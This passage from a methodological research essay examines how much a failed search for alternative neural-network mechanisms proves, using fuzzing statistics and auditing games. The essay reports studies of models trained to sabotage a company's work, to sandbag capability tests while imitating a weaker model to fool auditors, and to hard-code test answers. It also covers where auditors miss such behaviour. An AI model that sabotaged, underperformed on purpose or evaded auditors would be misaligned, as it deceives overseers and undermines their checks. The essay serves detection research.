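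These audits often failed even when the tools had produced useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Detection power therefore depends on both the chance that a search reaches an alternative and the chance that a person or program recognises it. Searches for circuits have the same problem, as when MAP-Elites discards {*v*₂, *v*₄} in the XOR network.

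Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a similar loss of evidence at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. The auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts clearly showed what the other two were doing, but the auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. The researcher's perfect score on three saboteurs only guarantees a detection power of at least 0.37, and the team had not trained these models to hide their sabotage.

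False alarms matter too. In a game by the UK AI Security Institute and others, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe, one team produced two models that deliberately underperformed on capability tests and three benign models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart without training the models. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two underperformers, so the only model it cleared was guilty. Suppose a search raises false alarms at rate *f*. After a clean result, the probability of an alternative is

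*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *f* equals *d*, this is just *p*, so a clean result is uninformative. If *f* is higher than *d*, a clean result should make us more suspicious. Nobody can estimate either rate well with so few models, and Taylor and colleagues say their game gives no quantitative detection rate.

In a second phase, the auditors were allowed to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer fully restored the performance of both underperformers, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. So the auditors could dependably remove the flaw but still couldn't reliably tell which models had it.

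### Natural alternatives may be harder to find

A perfect score on planted alternatives is weak evidence that a search can find other kinds. Suppose a search has a detection power of 0.86 for alternatives like the planted ones, but only half of the natural alternatives are like them, and it finds just one in ten of the rest. Its overall detection power is then 0.48. A failed search would lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.34, whereas we would calculate 0.12 from the planted alternatives alone.

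A search is likely to find planted mechanisms more easily than natural ones. People usually plant mechanisms that they can describe, and a search designed by people with similar ideas may be good at finding those. A planted mechanism may also use its own components, whereas a natural one could share most of its heads with the main mechanism.

The method of planting can also leave obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models trained for a narrow purpose with their originals. An AI agent could work out the purpose of the training from the differences between the models' internal states, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those from realistic training on varied data, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

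But planted flaws aren't always too easy to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training can damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. They examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into predicted words. The lens revealed the quirks better in models that had stayed closer to the original, and its success correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. They also advise against mixing chat data into the training by default, because it made some models less natural in other respects.

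We therefore can't assume that results from planted alternatives err in any particular direction. It would be safer to plant alternatives of many kinds and measure *d* for each. Wang, Bau and Wallace's method could also supply different strengths. They take a weighted average of the original model's weights and the trained model's weights:

(1 − *q*) × original + *q* × trained

Lowering *q* is meant to keep the model natural, but it also weakens the planted behaviour. Researchers could measure detection power at several values of *q*, excluding any model in which the planted mechanism no longer passes the quality test. If detection power falls sharply as *q* decreases, a perfect score at full strength offers little reassurance.

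### What repeated runs add

Suppose we run the same search *n* times from independent random starting points and find mechanism A every time. If each run had probability *q* of finding something else, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 20 runs, the rule gives 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

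A failed search puts an upper bound on how often the same search would find an alternative, but doesn't show whether one exists. Teney and colleagues trained 160 networks on their four-block images without a diversity penalty, and all of them relied on the handwritten digit. By the rule of three, fewer than 2% of such runs would rely on anything else, even though each of the other three blocks allowed another solution.

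If the runs find several mechanisms, we can also estimate how many they missed. Ecologists use the rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they haven't seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. A "species" here is a path that an input takes through the program.

Suppose 20 independent runs find mechanism A 17 times, B twice and C once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new mechanism is the number of mechanisms found exactly once divided by the number of runs, which here is 1/20, or 5%. The reasoning is that any of the 20 runs could have come last, and only the run that found C would then have added a mechanism that the other 19 had missed. If 5% is right, another 20 runs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one new mechanism, so it would be too early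 to stop.

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of mechanisms from the number found, *S*, the number found once, *f*₁, and the number found twice, *f*₂:

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

In our example this is 3 + (19/20) × 1/2, or about 3.5. This estimate is best read as a minimum, because the sample may miss very rare mechanisms. Both estimates are also very rough when they depend on one or two runs. If the run that found C had found A instead, the Good-Turing estimate would have been zero, but that would not have proved that there was nothing left to find.

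Böhme had far more data. After 12 hours on a widely used image library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, these figures were 8 in 10 million and 98%. The fuzzer had found no crashes. Since a new crash would count as a new path, the next input was no more likely to cause a crash than to take a new path. Böhme notes that such estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

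To use these formulas, we have to decide when two runs have found the same mechanism. If we count circuits as different whenever their edges differ, almost every run finds a new "mechanism", and the estimated chance of finding another stays close to 100% even if all the circuits do the same computation. If we group circuits too coarsely, the estimate could be zero even though we have overlooked a second mechanism.

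The meaning of the 5% also depends on what each run does. If each run trains a new model, the next model trained by the same procedure has about a 5% chance of using a mechanism we haven't seen. If each run looks for a circuit in the same model, the next search has about a 5% chance of finding a new one, but the estimate doesn't measure how often the model uses that circuit. In either case, B and C would already refute the single-mechanism claim if they are genuine, so the estimate would be more useful for testing a different claim, such as that a monitor covers every mechanism.

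### When the runs aren't independent

The rule of three and both ecological estimates assume that the runs are independent and that the chance of finding each mechanism is the same in every run. Many of the best search methods are designed to violate these assumptions.

A greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them to reach more. MAP-Elites similarly builds on candidates it has already found. In his first study, Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well for such a fuzzer. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer accumulates these inputs, so an early estimate can be much too low. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders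 of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

The estimate can also be too high when discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces of code that only one test has reached jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate divides this number by 100, which gives an impossible probability of 10.2. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece of code. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's typical error was one-fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. Counting edges in a search for circuits could lead to the same mistake, because one new circuit may add hundreds of edges that no earlier circuit contained.

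Sequential repulsion breaks the assumptions most severely. After it finds mechanism A, it penalises later runs for finding A again, so the search may find each mechanism only once, however common that mechanism is. If the first three of five runs find A, B and C and the last two find nothing, the Good-Turing estimate is 3/5. That value reflects the penalty and does not measure what remains to be found.

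Researchers can still use the estimates if they repeat the entire repulsion search many times, each time from a new random start and without information from the other searches. Each complete search then counts as one sample. If 20 searches all find A and B, and one of them also finds C, Lee and Böhme's method gives a 1/20 chance that the next complete search finds something new. This takes 20 times the computation of a single search. It also doesn't help find solutions that all 20 searches miss for the same reason, such as the limits of the measure of difference.

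### The lesson from adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial examples shows the risk of trusting a weak search. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer, such as a photograph with invisible changes to its pixels. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed many defences and reported that standard attacks failed against them. Other researchers then broke many of these defences with stronger attacks tailored to them.

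Some defences against adversarial examples made the model's gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that followed the gradients got stuck, and the designers mistook this for safety. An attack is a search for an input on which the defence fails, and these searches had low detection power. A search for circuits that adjusts edges by gradient descent could get stuck in a similar way.

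Taylor and colleagues' auditing game showed the same pattern on a small scale. In a trial round, the team that trained the models made only a token effort to fool the auditors, and simple methods such as reading transcripts mostly worked. In the final round, the team trained its underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, and the same methods failed. The trial round was therefore poor evidence of how well those methods would work against a serious opponent.

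Statistical estimates have the same limit. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a Good-Turing estimate covers an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, but not one with a better tool. Researchers who report finding no second mechanism should therefore let other people try, and at least one search should target the most likely weakness of the original. For instance, if the original search followed gradients, another could change edges at random.

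### Four outcomes that look alike

Researchers may write "we found no alternative" after any of four quite different outcomes.

| What happened | How to recognise it | What it says about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser failed | The search also misses planted alternatives, or can't find the original circuit again without a penalty | Almost nothing |
| The quality test was too strict | Dissimilar candidates score just below the threshold | It supports the claim only for that threshold |
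| The alternatives were the same mechanism | Different circuits pass the test but respond in the same way to interventions that should separate their algorithms | It gives some support, if the same search finds planted second mechanisms |
| The search exhausted the space | The researchers tested every candidate, or have a proof that covers all of them | It settles the claim within that space |

To check whether the optimiser failed, we can test the search on easier problems that it ought to solve. Without the penalty for resembling the original circuit, it should find that circuit again. If we start it close to a planted alternative, it should stay there. If more computation keeps producing better candidates, the search hasn't finished.

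When researchers report only the candidates that passed, readers can easily overlook how strict the quality test was. If the threshold is 95% accuracy and the best dissimilar circuit scores 94%, reporting "no alternative" hides a circuit that may do the task almost as well as the original. Reporting the best score at each level of overlap would be better, because readers could then apply their own threshold. The result can also depend on how much of the task the test covers. Chen and colleagues' search for IOI sheaves without the three-edge core failed until they split the task into two templates, so the failure depended on requiring one circuit to handle both.

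If every alternative the search finds turns out to be the same mechanism, the optimiser evidently works and the quality test can be passed, which makes this the most informative of the inconclusive outcomes. It is still inconclusive because the measure of difference may have rewarded superficial changes, in which case it would not have steered the search towards a different computation.

Only an exhaustive search like Yavuz's, or a valid certificate, gives a detection power of 1, and only for the candidates it covers. It is easy to confuse a failed optimiser with an exhausted space. For example, either one can trigger Ross and colleagues' stopping rule.

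### What to report

A report of a failed search should contain enough information for readers to estimate *d* and choose their own *p*. It should state:

- the exact claim, including the behaviour, the level of description, and whether the claim concerns one model, all its inputs or all models with the behaviour;
- which candidates the search could reach and which it could not;
- the quality test, including the type of ablation, the threshold and the score of the original circuit;
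- the measure of difference, and the intervention that decides whether two circuits share a mechanism;
- the number of runs, the computation they used, whether they were independent, and how the researchers decided when to stop;
- the results of every run, including abandoned versions of the search and the best candidates that failed the test;
- how many planted alternatives the search found, how the researchers made them, and how many false alarms it raised on models without one;
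- which of the four outcomes the researchers think occurred, and why.

The power analysis by Bayat Makou and colleagues already provides some of this information for their transfer test.

Researchers could report the main result in a few sentences. For example, they might say that they ran 20 independent searches of one model for circuits with at least 95% accuracy and at most 20% edge overlap with the original, and that every circuit they found used mechanism A. They might add that the same search, run once on each test model, found 18 of 20 planted alternatives and raised no false alarms on 20 controls. A reader who started with *p* at 0.5 could use the lower bound of 0.72 for *d* and conclude that the probability of an alternative like the planted ones, within the permitted overlap, is now at most about 0.22. The reader should not change their probability for alternatives that share more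 than 20% of their edges with the original.
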